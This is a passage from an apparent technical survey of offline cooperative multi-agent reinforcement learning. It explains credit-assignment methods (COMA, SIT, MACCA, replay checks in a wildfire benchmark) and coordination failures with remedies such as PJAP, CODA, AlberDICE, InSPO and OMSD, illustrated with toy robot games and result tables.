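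The estimate of 0.2 accurately describes the log and may rest on thousands of entries, so neither more data from the same partner nor a penalty on unseen actions would correct it. A central critic that takes both robots' actions as input can learn that lifting with a competent partner is worth 1. But a policy update such as CFCQL's still averages over the partner's logged actions, which gives 0.2 again.

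### Correcting for a partner's past mistakes

Jiang and Lu (2021), in *Offline Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study a version of this problem in which each agent has a separate log containing only its own actions, as might happen with vehicles from different companies. To each agent, the others are part of the environment. The probability of reaching a next state s′ after action aᵢ is then

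P(s′|s, aᵢ) = Σ P_env(s′|s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · β₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s),

summed over the teammates' actions. After training, the teammates follow new policies instead of β₋ᵢ, so the probabilities in the log are out of date. Jiang and Lu make two corrections.

*Value deviation* multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by 1 + (V(s′) − V̄)/|V̄|, where V̄ is the average value of the next states, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes good outcomes more likely, on the assumption that the teammates are improving too. For the crate, the next states have values 1 and 0, with an average of 0.2, so the multipliers are 5 and 0. The probability of success rises from 20% to 100%, and the value of lifting rises from 0.2 to 1.

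*Transition normalisation* makes all the next states that followed an action in the log equally likely. It is meant to bring the agents' estimates closer together, since agents with different logs may value the same states differently.

Jiang and Lu use a game in which two agents each choose A or B to illustrate the problem. The pair earns 6 if the first agent picks B and the second picks A, 5 if the first picks A and the second picks B, and 1 if they match. In the log, the first agent picked A 80% of the time and the second picked it 40% of the time. The table applies the two formulas to this game.

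| Probabilities used | First agent: A, B | Second agent: A, B | Choices | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 3.4, 3.0 | 2.0, 4.2 | A, B | 5 |
| Value deviation only | 4.5, 5.0 | 4.0, 4.8 | B, B | 1 |
| Normalisation only | 3.0, 3.5 | 3.5, 3.0 | B, A | 6 |
| Both | 4.3, 5.3 | 5.3, 4.3 | B, A | 6 |

Optimism alone makes the result worse here, because it changes only one agent's choice. Both corrections act as weights on the training loss, so Jiang and Lu could add them to BCQ, CQL and TD3+BC. They report substantial improvements on particle, MuJoCo and StarCraft tasks.

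The corrections assume that a better teammate could prevent every bad outcome. If the lift failed 80% of the time because the crate jammed at random, its true value would stay at 0.2 whatever the partner learned. Value deviation would still raise the estimate to 1, and the robot would choose the lift over a reliable 0.3. An agent whose log omits its teammates' actions cannot distinguish random failures from those a teammate caused, so this remedy for undervaluation can cause over-optimisation.

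### The counterfactual baseline

When the log does contain joint actions, a learner can ask how much one agent's action changed the result. An early answer, the *difference reward*, subtracts the reward the team would have earned if the agent had taken some default action. Computing it usually requires a simulator. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the simulator with a central critic. Their online method, COMA, gives agent i the credit

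Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ|hᵢ) · Q(s, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the agent's own possible actions. The second term is the *counterfactual baseline*. It is the average value of the agent's alternatives, weighted by how often its policy takes them, with the teammates' actions held fixed. Subtracting it does not change the expected policy gradient, and it removes much of the noise that comes from what the teammates did.

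Suppose the first robot chooses the crate and the parcel equally often. If the partner grips, the baseline is (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65 and the credit for lifting is 0.35. If the partner fumbles, the baseline is 0.15 and the credit is −0.15. With a partner who grips 20% of the time, the average credit for lifting is −0.05, so even exact credit steers the robot away from the crate. The average turns positive once the partner grips more than 30% of the time. This can happen in online training as the partner improves, but in a fixed log the partner's grip rate stays at 20%.

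The baseline also needs reliable values for the alternative actions. COMA trains its critic on fresh data from the current policies, but an offline critic may have no data on some alternatives. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, proves that if the critic can take any value at an unseen alternative, changing that value by λ doesn't affect the training error but changes the logged action's credit by −pλ, where p is the policy's probability of taking the alternative. For example, if the critic values an unseen action 35 too high and p is 0.1, the logged action's credit is 3.5 too low. The unseen action's own credit is 31.5 too high, so the policy moves towards it.

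Such gaps are common in large teams. If five robots with three actions each act uniformly at random, then after 100 visits to a state, the probability that a given joint action is missing from the data is (242/243)¹⁰⁰, or 66%. With eight robots it is 98%. Neural networks generalise between joint actions, but their estimates for missing ones cannot be checked against the data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) likewise states that, in teams of language models, past runs cannot show what starting an extra agent contributed unless they cover both starting and not starting it, or the analyst makes further assumptions.

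*Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends COMA by averaging over the actions of several agents at once, to capture contributions that depend on a group. With a fixed log, this would require even more joint actions that the log may not contain.

### Sharing good trajectories between agents

In *Learning from Good Trajectories in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2022) propose Shared Individual Trajectories (SIT), a method for learning from teams of uneven skill. In their example, a skilled worker and an unskilled one each operate a robotic arm, and the two arms lift a large round object together. Both arms receive the same reward, which is the object's height. A method that imitates the logged data will train one arm to copy the unskilled worker. SIT estimates which arm performed well and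 lets both learn from that arm's trajectories.

SIT begins by splitting the reward. A network f estimates an individual reward from each agent's observation and action, and an attention mechanism gives each agent a weight λᵢ that depends on the state. Training minimises

( Σ λᵢ · f(oᵢ, aᵢ) − r )²,

where r is the shared reward in the log. Tian and colleagues train five such networks. The average of λᵢ · f(oᵢ, aᵢ) over the five becomes agent i's reward, and their standard deviation uᵢ measures how uncertain it is.

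SIT then divides each joint trajectory into one trajectory per agent, sums that agent's estimated rewards, and samples trajectories with higher totals more often. The probability of sampling a trajectory with priority p is proportional to exp(p/α). All agents of the same type sample from the same pool, so a Zealot in StarCraft can learn from what a better Zealot did. With the published settings (priorities scaled to run from 0 to 20, and α = 0.2), a trajectory whose priority is one point lower than another's is sampled about 148 times less often. Training therefore concentrates on the trajectories with the highest totals, including any whose totals are overestimated.

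Finally, each agent trains a critic and an actor on these trajectories. The critic takes the agent's own history and action, plus all agents' observations combined by a graph attention network. The critic's target uses the next action in the log. The actor imitates logged actions with exponential weights like ICQ's. Dividing both losses by uᵢ makes uncertain rewards count for less.

To test SIT, Tian and colleagues built *agent-wise imbalanced* datasets. They saved QMIX policies at different points in training, sorted them by return into random, medium and expert pools, and assembled teams from different pools. Each dataset has 10,000 trajectories. The table gives the average returns for four of the StarCraft datasets, where returns can range from roughly 0 to 20.

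| Map | Agents in the data | Return in the data | Behaviour cloning | ICQ | SIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 1 random, 1 expert | 9.9 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 16.5 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 2 random, 1 expert | 7.1 | 7.6 | 13.5 | 17.8 |
| 2s3z | 2 random, 3 expert | 7.0 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 14.8 |
| 8m | 1 random, 7 expert | 9.9 | 9.6 | 13.4 | 14.8 |

SIT had the highest return on all 22 imbalanced datasets, which also covered particle tasks and MuJoCo. On ordinary datasets, where agents had similar skill, it did about as well as ICQ, which suggests that its gains come from handling the imbalance and not from being a better learner in general. In a preliminary test on 3s_vs_5z, randomly swapping observations and actions between agents did not help ICQ, so sharing data is not enough without a way to select good trajectories.

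The agents' estimated rewards also followed the expected order. On 2s3z, for instance, the random Stalker received less than the expert one. But when Tian and colleagues replaced the attention-weighted sum with a monotonic mixing network like QMIX's, the ranking was wrong and the policies were worse. They could recognise the error because they had chosen which policies produced the data, information that someone with only a real log would not have.

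SIT can only share good behaviour that appears in the logged data. If every logged arm of one type performed badly, arms of that type have no good trajectory to learn from. Sharing also assumes that behaviour that worked for one agent will work for another in its place, alongside different teammates.

### A causal model of individual rewards

Another method that splits the shared reward is MACCA, short for Multi-Agent Causal Credit Assignment. Wang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *MACCA*, model where each agent's reward comes from, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the work in 2025. Their causal graph has a node for every component of the agents' states and actions, a hidden individual reward for each agent, and the shared reward R. Arrows lead from the components to the individual rewards, and from those to R:

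rᵢ = f(cᵢˢ ⊙ s, cᵢᵃ ⊙ a, i, εᵢ)

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Here s and a contain the states and actions of all the agents, and εᵢ is random noise. The *masks* cᵢˢ and cᵢᵃ consist of zeros and ones, and the product ⊙ deletes every component whose mask entry is zero. In Cooperative Navigation, for example, an agent's mask should keep its distances to the landmarks and delete the communication channels, which that task does not use.

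One network predicts the masks and another, ψ, predicts the rewards. They train together to minimise

E[ ( R − Σ ψ(ĉᵢˢ, ĉᵢᵃ, s, a, i) )² ] + λ₁ Σ ‖ĉᵢˢ‖₁ + λ₂ Σ ‖ĉᵢᵃ‖₁.

The first term makes the predicted rewards add up to the shared reward. The others penalise the size of the masks, so each predicted reward tends to depend on few components. MACCA then replaces R in each log entry with the agent's predicted reward and trains the agents separately with an existing offline method.

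Wang, Du and colleagues added MACCA to three such methods. The averages below are normalised scores over 12 particle datasets and win rates over 11 StarCraft datasets.

| Method | Particle tasks: alone | With MACCA | StarCraft: alone | With MACCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CQL | 24.9 | 46.6 | 12% | 37% |
| OMAR | 44.7 | 64.3 | 23% | 50% |
| ICQ | 33.4 | 58.5 | 20% | 52% |

MACCA improved all three methods on every dataset. The clearest evidence that credit assignment was the problem comes from expert data for Cooperative Navigation. OMAR scored 114.9 when it received the true individual rewards but about 44 when it received their sum. When MACCA split that sum among the agents, OMAR scored 111.7. OMAR also scored 114.9 in the CFCQL comparison, which suggests that it received individual rewards there too.

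The particle tests favour MACCA because the researchers created the shared reward by adding up individual rewards, which they then hid, so MACCA's central assumption was true by construction. The StarCraft baselines may also be weak. ICQ won 38% of battles on expert data for 5m_vs_6m, whereas plain behaviour cloning won 82% in Shao and colleagues' experiments, which used different data. The datasets carry the usual labels (random, medium and so on), and none deliberately combines skilled and unskilled agents in the same episode. SIT's experiments are therefore more direct evidence on uneven teams.

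### When the split is wrong

The MACCA paper proves that the masks and the reward function are *identifiable*, meaning that enough data would determine them. The proof assumes that the log records every agent's state and action, the noise is independent and additive, and statistical independence in the data matches the structure of the graph (the Markov and faithfulness conditions).

These assumptions do not seem sufficient. Suppose the team receives a reward of 10 whenever a charging dock is free. Giving each robot 5 fits the data perfectly, and so does giving one robot 15 and the other −5. With the second split, the robot given −5 would learn to keep the dock occupied, and the team would lose its reward of 10. The proof finds a unique answer by ridge regression, a form of least squares that also penalises large weights. That penalty picks a single solution even when many fit the data equally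 well, so uniqueness does not show that the solution is correct. Similarly, MACCA's penalty on the masks favours a split that depends on few components, whether or not that split is the true one.

An inferred reward is thus also a learned objective that agents can over-optimise. MACCA applies its reward model only to logged entries, but the correct split of a logged reward depends on what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. If two robots always lifted together, we cannot tell from the log how much each contributed. A conservative penalty guards against a critic that overvalues unseen actions, but it would not help here, because the actions with the wrong credit are well represented in the data.

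Assigning credit badly can also be worse than not assigning it at all. On expert data for 5m_vs_6m, OMAR won 44% of battles with the shared reward. When MACCA split the reward without masks, so that every component of the state and joint action could affect every agent's reward, the win rate fell to 38%. With the full method it was 73%. The strength of the mask penalty, λ₁, also mattered, with final scores in Cooperative Navigation of 69.0 at zero, 111.7 at 0.007 and 59.2 at 0.5. The masks are less interpretable than they appear, because the network that predicts them takes the whole state and joint action as input, so a component that the mask removes can still influence the reward by changing the mask.

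Neither a correct split nor a good fit to the shared reward solves the crate problem. If each robot's reward depends only on its own action, the best-fitting sum assigns lifting a reward 0.1 lower than carrying the parcel, because the partner usually fumbled. MACCA allows one robot's reward to depend on the other's action. But at least when MACCA is combined with independent CQL or OMAR, each agent's critic takes only that agent's observation and action as input, so it averages over the partner's logged behaviour and again assigns the parcel a higher value.

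*A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with MACCA's, replaces the sum with a general nonlinear mixture of individual rewards. This mixture can represent rewards that require cooperation, and the team shows that the individual rewards are identifiable under their own assumptions. However, SIT's failure with a monotonic mixing network suggests that a more flexible formula can assign credit less accurately.

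A safer option is to redistribute rewards in a way that cannot change which policy is best. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) makes this a requirement for any credit method. Its own method is equivalent to *potential-based reward shaping*, which adds a bonus when agents move to a promising state and subtracts it when they leave. The best policy therefore stays the same no matter how inaccurate the model behind the bonus is. In offline training, the critic could still overvalue actions missing from the log, because the guarantee would cover only the reward.

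### Checking credit by replay

Moghaddasi's wildfire benchmark, FLARE, tests credit assignment directly. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire on a 64 × 64 grid, each choosing among 20 actions at every step. The simulator can save its state at any moment, including that of its random number generator, and replay from there with a different action under the same random events. The agents train online, so the results bear on offline learning only indirectly.

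Replay can be used to compute an exact difference reward for training, which is the amount of burning that an agent's intervention prevented in that step. Moghaddasi compared this reward with three other signals, using eight training runs for each and the same actor settings throughout. The runs were compared by burn score, which averages burning time over the map, so lower is better. Accurate credit clearly helped in this task. The score was 20.9% with the exact difference reward, compared with 24.7% with a simple reward for working close to the fire and 26.6% with the shared reward. A COMA-style critic did not supply accurate credit, and its score of 27.0% was no better than that of the shared reward.

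Replays can also be used to grade critics. Moghaddasi tried each of an agent's 20 actions from a saved moment, played the episode to its end at least 16 times per action, and compared the measured credit with the critic's. The four critics tested predicted the team's return well, with R² between 0.91 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But their errors in credit were 9 to 42 times larger than the error from giving every action zero credit. They also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, and so did untrained critics.

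A critic can predict returns well and still assign credit badly, because a single action has so little effect on the total. For one of the critics, the typical error in the predicted return was about 0.0117, while the typical credit measured by replay was about 0.00014, roughly 80 times smaller. An error that hardly affects R² can therefore be much larger than the credit itself. SIT and MACCA both train their reward models to match a team total, so a close match on held-out log entries would also be weak evidence that they divide that total correctly among the agents.

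Even 256 replays per action, which Moghaddasi tried for one critic, gave results too noisy to establish which of an agent's actions was best. The errors in the size of the credit may also overstate the harm, because the training algorithm rescales credit within each batch. A critic whose credit was uniformly 20 times too large would therefore train the same policy as an exact one. Four of the eight policies trained with learned credit had also become stuck, which complicates the comparison of burn scores. The limit on action scores had allowed this, but removing it did not help. Learned credit then scored 27.3%, against 26.6% for the shared reward.

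Researchers who develop offline methods could use replay too, since their datasets usually come from simulators. They could restore logged moments, change one agent's action at a time and compare the result with the inferred reward. In the particle tasks, they could also compare each inferred reward with the true individual reward they had hidden. Disagreement between SIT's five reward networks is easier to compute and doesn't require a simulator. It should be high where different splits fit equally well, but as with SPaCQL's critics, all five may make the same mistake.

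## Coordination failures that remain when values are accurate

In the crate example, the robot chose the parcel even with accurate values because its policy update averaged over the logged partner's mistakes. In *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (2024), Tilbury and colleagues study this problem in small games where the agents know the reward function exactly, so errors in the critic cannot cause the failure.

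The usual policy update has been called *Best Response Under Data* (BRUD). To update one agent, training takes that agent's action from its current policy and its teammates' actions from the logged data, then shifts the policy towards actions that have higher value when combined with those teammates' actions. CFCQL updates its continuous policies this way, and so does the centralised version of OMAR.

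### A product of two actions

In the sign-agreement game, two agents each choose a number, x and y, and both receive the product xy as their reward. The reward is positive when both numbers have the same sign. The game has one state and lasts one step, so each agent's policy is the number it currently chooses.

The reward rises fastest in the direction (y, x), because a small change in x changes it in proportion to y, and a small change in y changes it in proportion to x. Under BRUD, each agent uses its teammate's average logged action in place of the teammate's current one. Tilbury and colleagues sampled the logged actions uniformly, with x and y both between −1 and 1, and the averages happened to be −0.02 for x and 0.04 for y. Every update is therefore a fixed multiple of (0.04, −0.02), whatever the agents are currently doing.

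From (1, 1), 100 steps of size 1 take the agents to (5, −1). The reward rises from 1 to about 1.12 in the first dozen steps, then falls to −5. Meanwhile, each agent's expected reward with its logged teammate rises, from 0.04 to 0.20 for the first agent and from −0.02 to 0.02 for the second. As in over-optimisation of a faulty critic, the training objective improves while the true return falls, but here the error is in each agent's assumption about its teammate.

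Pessimism about values cannot fix this, because the values are correct and the log covers the square evenly. A penalty on unlogged actions could at most stop the agents at the edge of the square. They would then settle at (1, −1), which has the lowest reward in the log, −1.

A larger log would not reliably help either. With more samples from the same even distribution, both averages shrink towards zero, but their signs still differ half the time. When they do, the updates eventually make the product negative.

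Agents that keep collecting data can recover from the same mistake. Tilbury and colleagues trained MADDPG online in this game with replay buffers of different sizes. The smallest buffer held only recent actions, and the policies took the best route to a high reward. Larger buffers held more outdated actions and led the agents on detours, but fresh data eventually brought them to a good solution in every case.

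If each agent responded to its teammate's current action, the reward would only rise from its value at (1, 1). But updating this way with a learned critic can fail badly, as it did for CFCQL on expert HalfCheetah data. BRUD stays closer to the logged data, but it trains each agent to work with its teammates' past behaviour.

### When more varied data hurt

The harm BRUD does depends on how the agents' actions interact. If the reward is x + y, each agent should increase its own action, whatever its teammate did in the data. If the reward is −(x − y)², the agents should choose the same action, but BRUD moves each one to its teammate's logged average. For example, if two robots waited at positions −0.5 and 0.5 in the data and now have to meet, BRUD would make them swap places.

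The Twin Peaks game has a more complicated reward:

R = −A(x² + y²) − Bx²y² + Cxy.

With A = 1, B = 4 and C = 5, the best joint actions are (0.61, 0.61) and (−0.61, −0.61), and both earn 0.56. Let m be the mean of the teammate's logged actions and σ their standard deviation. The average of y² over the log is m² + σ², so BRUD stops changing x when

−2Ax − 2Bx(m² + σ²) + Cm = 0, which gives x = Cm / (2A + 2B(m² + σ²)).

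The table applies this formula to logs centred exactly on the optimum, with m = 0.61 for both agents.

| Standard deviation σ of the logged actions | Action each agent learns | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The spread matters because of the term x²y². If a teammate's action is sometimes very large, a large x lowers the average reward, so the agent learns a smaller one. An action of 0.24 is the best choice when the teammate's actions still vary that much. After training, however, the teammate's actions no longer vary, and both agents would earn more at 0.61.

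If the log is centred on zero, m = 0 and both agents learn to choose 0, which earns nothing. This holds however much data there is and however widely it is spread. Better coverage normally makes value estimates more accurate, but in this game it can make the policy update worse.

### Sampling joint actions close to the current policy

Tilbury and colleagues propose changing which log entries the agents train on. Their method, *proximal joint-action prioritisation* (PJAP), samples an entry more often if its joint action is close to what the current policies would do. The priority of an entry is

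max( exp(−αd²), ε ),

where d is the distance between the logged joint action and the current one, α controls how quickly priority falls with distance, and ε is a small minimum that keeps distant entries in occasional use. In the games, d adds up the absolute differences between the agents' actions.

Suppose α = 1 and the current policies choose the joint action (1, 1). A logged joint action of (0.9, 0.8) is 0.3 away and has a priority of 0.91, while (−0.5, 0.7) is 1.8 away and has a priority of 0.04. Training samples the first about 23 times as often as the second. If all the sampled actions were extremely close to the current ones, the BRUD update would match the true direction of improvement.

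In Twin Peaks, MADDPG with PJAP found the optimum at every spread that Tilbury and colleagues tried, whereas plain MADDPG found it only when the spread was zero. They also added PJAP to MADDPG combined with CQL, and report that it improved performance on two datasets for two-agent HalfCheetah. There, they measured the average distance between the current policies' actions and those along a whole logged trajectory, and confirmed that PJAP reduced it. They caution that a good distance measure is hard to find when actions have many dimensions, and that the games have only two agents, no changing state and a known reward.

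PJAP can only sample joint actions that are in the log. In a large team, few of these are likely to be close to the current policy for every agent at once. If none is close, every priority equals ε, and training draws uniformly from the log, as it would without PJAP.

### Generating data for the current policies

*CODA* (Hedman, Tessera and colleagues, 2026) generates new entries instead of searching the log for suitable ones. It trains a diffusion model on logged joint trajectories, including states, observations, actions and rewards. While the model removes noise, CODA steers it towards what the agents would do under their current policies. It periodically generates new trajectories as those policies change.

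At each step, the model moves the unfinished trajectory τ in the direction

∇ log p(τ) + λ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|oₜ).

The first term makes τ more like the logged trajectories. The second, the *guidance term*, has strength λ and pushes every agent's actions towards those that the current joint policy π makes more likely given the observations oₜ. The resulting trajectories approximately follow the logged distribution multiplied by π(aₜ|oₜ)^λ at each step.

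Suppose a robot waited in 90% of logged cases and went in 10%, but its new policy goes 90% of the time. At λ = 1, the opposing probabilities balance, and the robot goes in half of the generated cases. At λ = 2, it goes in 90%, which matches the new policy, and at λ = 3, it goes in 99%. An exact correction would also divide by the old policy's probabilities. Hedman and colleagues omit this step because the old policy is usually unknown and dividing by very small probabilities is unstable. An action with zero probability under the generator stays at zero for any λ.

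CODA reached the optimum in both the sign-agreement game and Twin Peaks. In Twin Peaks, MADDPG ended at (0, 0) whether it was trained on the original log, on unguided generated data or on generated data with high Q-values. Selecting for high Q-values appeared to solve the sign-agreement game, even though the data still did not respond to changes in the policies. Hedman and colleagues attribute this result to the limits on the actions. One agent quickly reached its limit, after which only the other could move, and it happened to move the right way.

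The results on simulated robots are much less clear. Hedman and colleagues combined MADDPG with a behaviour-cloning term and trained it without generated data, with unguided generated data, or with CODA. On replay data for two-agent HalfCheetah, CODA had the highest average return, 6,925, but the next best method averaged 6,855, and the difference is smaller than either method's standard error. On good data, all three methods averaged between 7,185 and 7,209. On poor data, unguided generation averaged 2,714 and CODA only 716. Hedman and colleagues suggest that, as the policies improved, they steered generation towards trajectories that the poor dataset could not support.

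The method also depends on the generator's accuracy. Guidance directly changes only the actions, so the generator has to supply rewards and later states that fit them. If it produces a falsely high reward for a joint action that is rare in the log, the agents will train on it. This is the same kind of extrapolation error that critics make. A conservative penalty would not help if it treated the generated entry as real data.

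Very strong guidance can move actions further from the current policy. In a simplified calculation, one guidance step multiplies an action's distance from the policy's preferred action by |1 − λ|, so the distance halves at λ = 0.5 but grows by half at λ = 2.5. The actual generator takes many steps and rescales the guidance, so these thresholds do not apply exactly, but Hedman and colleagues observed the same pattern. As λ rose, the generated actions became more likely under the current policy, then suddenly much less likely. Learned simulators can also show agents how their teammates now behave, by playing the current policies forward step by step.

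### Data that mix incompatible conventions

A team can also fail by copying good data. Suppose the five robots in the aisle avoid collisions as long as they all move forward or all move back. They all moved forward in half of the log and all moved back in the other half. If each robot has a separate policy that matches its own logged frequencies, it will move forward half the time, independently of the others. All five then move in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. In the other 94% of cases, some move forward while others move back. Two robots would move in the same direction 50% of the time.

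Qiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition*, derive the general formula for the chance of a mismatch, 1 − 2^(1−n) for n agents. The same reasoning gives 1 − K^(1−n) for K equally common conventions, or 99% for five agents with three conventions. Logs can contain several conventions when someone combines recordings of different teams or training runs. Qiao and colleagues add that datasets often omit the identities of similar agents, which mixes up their roles. Online training usually avoids the problem because the agents adapt to each other until they settle on one convention.

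Keeping each agent close to its own logged behaviour makes coordination failures worse. In the doorway example (5 if exactly one robot goes, 0 if neither does, −10 if both do), suppose each robot goes alone in half of the log. The table gives the KL divergence of two possible joint policies from this log.

| New policies | Sum of each robot's divergence from its own log | Divergence from the joint log | Average reward |
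|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot goes half the time, independently | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| The first always goes, the second always waits | 1.39 | 0.69 | 5 |

Penalising each robot's own divergence from the logged behaviour favours the policies under which the robots collide a quarter of the time. A penalty on their joint divergence rules these policies out, because they can produce joint actions that are not in the log. The robots also need a way to choose the same convention, since the log alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

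### Updating one agent at a time

*AlberDICE* (Matsunaga, Lee et al., 2023) solves this by training the agents one at a time. Each agent looks for its best response to the others' current policies, which stay fixed while it learns, instead of to the logged behaviour.

Suppose the doorway log contains all four combinations equally often. Going then earns (5 − 10)/2 = −2.5 on average and waiting earns 2.5, because the teammate goes half the time. Under BRUD, both robots therefore learn to wait and earn nothing. If they take turns learning, the first robot learns to wait, and the second then learns that its best response to a waiting robot is to go, which earns 5.

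The log can still supply the training data. AlberDICE resamples its entries in proportion to

(probability of the teammates' actions under their current policies) / (probability of those actions in the log, given this agent's action).

Once the first robot always waits, entries in which it went get a weight of 0, so the second robot trains only on entries in which the first waited. The weight's denominator is conditioned on the learning agent's own action, so it accounts for coordination in the old team.

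AlberDICE maximises the expected reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence between the new and logged distributions of states and joint actions. It learns one number per state instead of a Q-value for every joint action, and it trains this number only on logged transitions, so unlogged joint actions never enter its bootstrapped targets. But turning the result into a policy requires estimates for all of an agent's actions, and Matsunaga and colleagues add a CQL penalty at that stage. Liu et al. point out that this step could still lead to joint actions outside the data.

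Liu et al.'s own method, In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization (InSPO), also updates the agents in turn, but each agent learns by weighted imitation of its own logged actions. They tested both methods on a game much like the doorway example. Two agents each choose A or B. They earn 1 if their choices differ, 0 if both choose A and −2 if both choose B. The table gives the average returns when each listed joint action is equally common in the log.

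| Joint actions in the log | Behaviour cloning | OMAR | CFCQL | OMIGA | AlberDICE | InSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB, BA | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.64 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AA, AB, BA | 0.23 | −2.00 | −0.38 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AA, AB, BA, BB | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.73 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In a log of AA, AB and BA, each agent always earned 1 when it chose B and 0.5 on average when it chose A. Both agents therefore learn to choose B, although BB never occurred, which explains OMAR's −2. When Liu et al. updated InSPO's agents simultaneously on this log, the agents also failed to learn the best policy and chose joint actions outside the data, so updating them in turn was essential.

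The Bridge task poses the same coordination problem over multiple time steps. Two agents start side by side on a narrow bridge, and one must back off to let the other cross first. The log contains only optimal crossings, with either agent going first, and has an average return of −1.26. AlberDICE scored −1.27 and InSPO −1.26. Behaviour cloning scored −2.21, and OMIGA and CFCQL did far worse, at −9.87 and −12.75, even though the log contained no mistakes.

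Realistic tasks do not always require such precise agreement. Matsunaga and colleagues trained teams of warehouse robots on two maps. On the larger map, with more narrow passages, AlberDICE had the highest return with two, four and six robots. With six, it scored 9.65, compared with 8.90 for behaviour cloning. On the smaller map, where robots can mostly pass each other freely, OMAR did better than AlberDICE with four and six robots, even though OMAR trains each agent separately.

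They also measured how often each method chose joint actions unlike those in two StarCraft datasets. A joint action counted as unfamiliar if its learned novelty score was higher than that of 99.9% of the logged actions. With eight Marines against nine, this happened in 54.7% of cases for ICQ, 16.5% for OMAR, 4.8% for AlberDICE and 0.1% for behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning's rate equals that of the log itself, so independent imitation evidently did not often combine incompatible conventions. AlberDICE still won 67% of battles, compared with 48% for behaviour cloning, so its advantage must come mainly from finding better actions rather than from resolving a conflict between conventions.

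### Choosing the better convention

Taking turns leads the agents to agree, but not necessarily on the best option. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that, in problems small enough to represent in a table, AlberDICE converges to a *Nash policy*, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The rewards in this guarantee include the penalty for departing from the data. A team may have several Nash policies, and which one it reaches depends on where training starts.

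Liu et al. illustrate this with a game in which two agents choose A, B or C. They earn 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, 20 if both choose C and −20 if they disagree. In the log, each agent chose A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, so both chose C in only 1% of entries. With such a teammate, choosing A earns 0 on average and choosing C earns −16. An agent that switches from A to C on its own therefore loses reward, even though both agents would earn 20 instead of 5 if they switched together.

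InSPO counters this by rewarding *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. If βᵢ is agent i's logged policy, α the weight of the penalty for departing from it and η the weight of the entropy reward, the new policy is proportional to

βᵢ(a|s)^(α/(α+η)) · exp( Qᵢ(s, a)/(α + η) ),

where Qᵢ averages over the teammates' latest policies. Raising βᵢ to a power below 1 makes rare actions count for more. At η = 4α, the logged ratio of eight A's to one C has the effect of only 1.5 to 1. C becomes more profitable than A once the teammate chooses it at least five-eighths as often, so an agent facing a teammate with these flattened frequencies would already prefer C.

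With this log, InSPO reached 20, while AlberDICE, OMAR, CFCQL and OMIGA settled at 5. When Liu et al. removed InSPO's entropy term, it too stayed at the inferior solution. When the three actions were equally common in the log, every method except behaviour cloning reached 20.

The entropy term could be risky in more complex problems because it shifts the policy towards actions that are rare in the log, and the values of those actions are the most likely to be wrong. The experiment could not expose this risk because a single log entry in this game gives the exact reward for a joint action. The proof that InSPO converges to a form of equilibrium also assumes that the agents that produced the log acted independently. A log that contains only AB and BA violates this assumption, though InSPO still solved that case.

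On 16 StarCraft datasets, InSPO won 55% of battles on average and CFCQL 54%. Liu et al. expected InSPO to have little advantage because StarCraft has few competing conventions and the agents have nearly identical goals. CFCQL's failures on the bridge and in the small games therefore do not imply that it will fail on most benchmarks, but benchmark results may be a poor guide to performance on tasks in which conventions conflict.

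### Conditioning on the agents that have already chosen

Qiao and colleagues focus on the penalty that keeps agents close to the data. Their method, OMSD, arranges the agents in a fixed order for training and writes the old team's behaviour as

β(a|s) = β₁(a₁|s) · β₂(a₂|s, a₁) · β₃(a₃|s, a₁, a₂) · …

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact however closely the old agents coordinated. OMSD compares each agent with its own factor, using the preceding agents' current actions. It adjusts agent i's action in the direction

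∂Q(s, a)/∂aᵢ + c · ∂ log βᵢ(aᵢ | s, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)/∂aᵢ,

where c sets the strength of the pull towards the data. A diffusion model for each agent estimates the second term, called a *score*, which gives *sequential score decomposition* its name. After training, the agents act simultaneously and need no information about each other's choices.

Qiao and colleagues demonstrate the idea with a game whose reward is the product of two agents' actions, as in the sign-agreement game. Their log has two clusters of joint actions, around (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8). Suppose the first agent has settled at 0.8 and the second is at −0.1. The second agent's logged actions, taken alone, pull it towards −0.8, the nearer cluster, but those logged when the first agent was near 0.8 pull it towards 0.8. OMSD reached a reward of 1 in every run. Versions that compared each agent only with its own log averaged 0,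 with a standard deviation of 1, as would happen if half the runs ended at 1 and half at −1.

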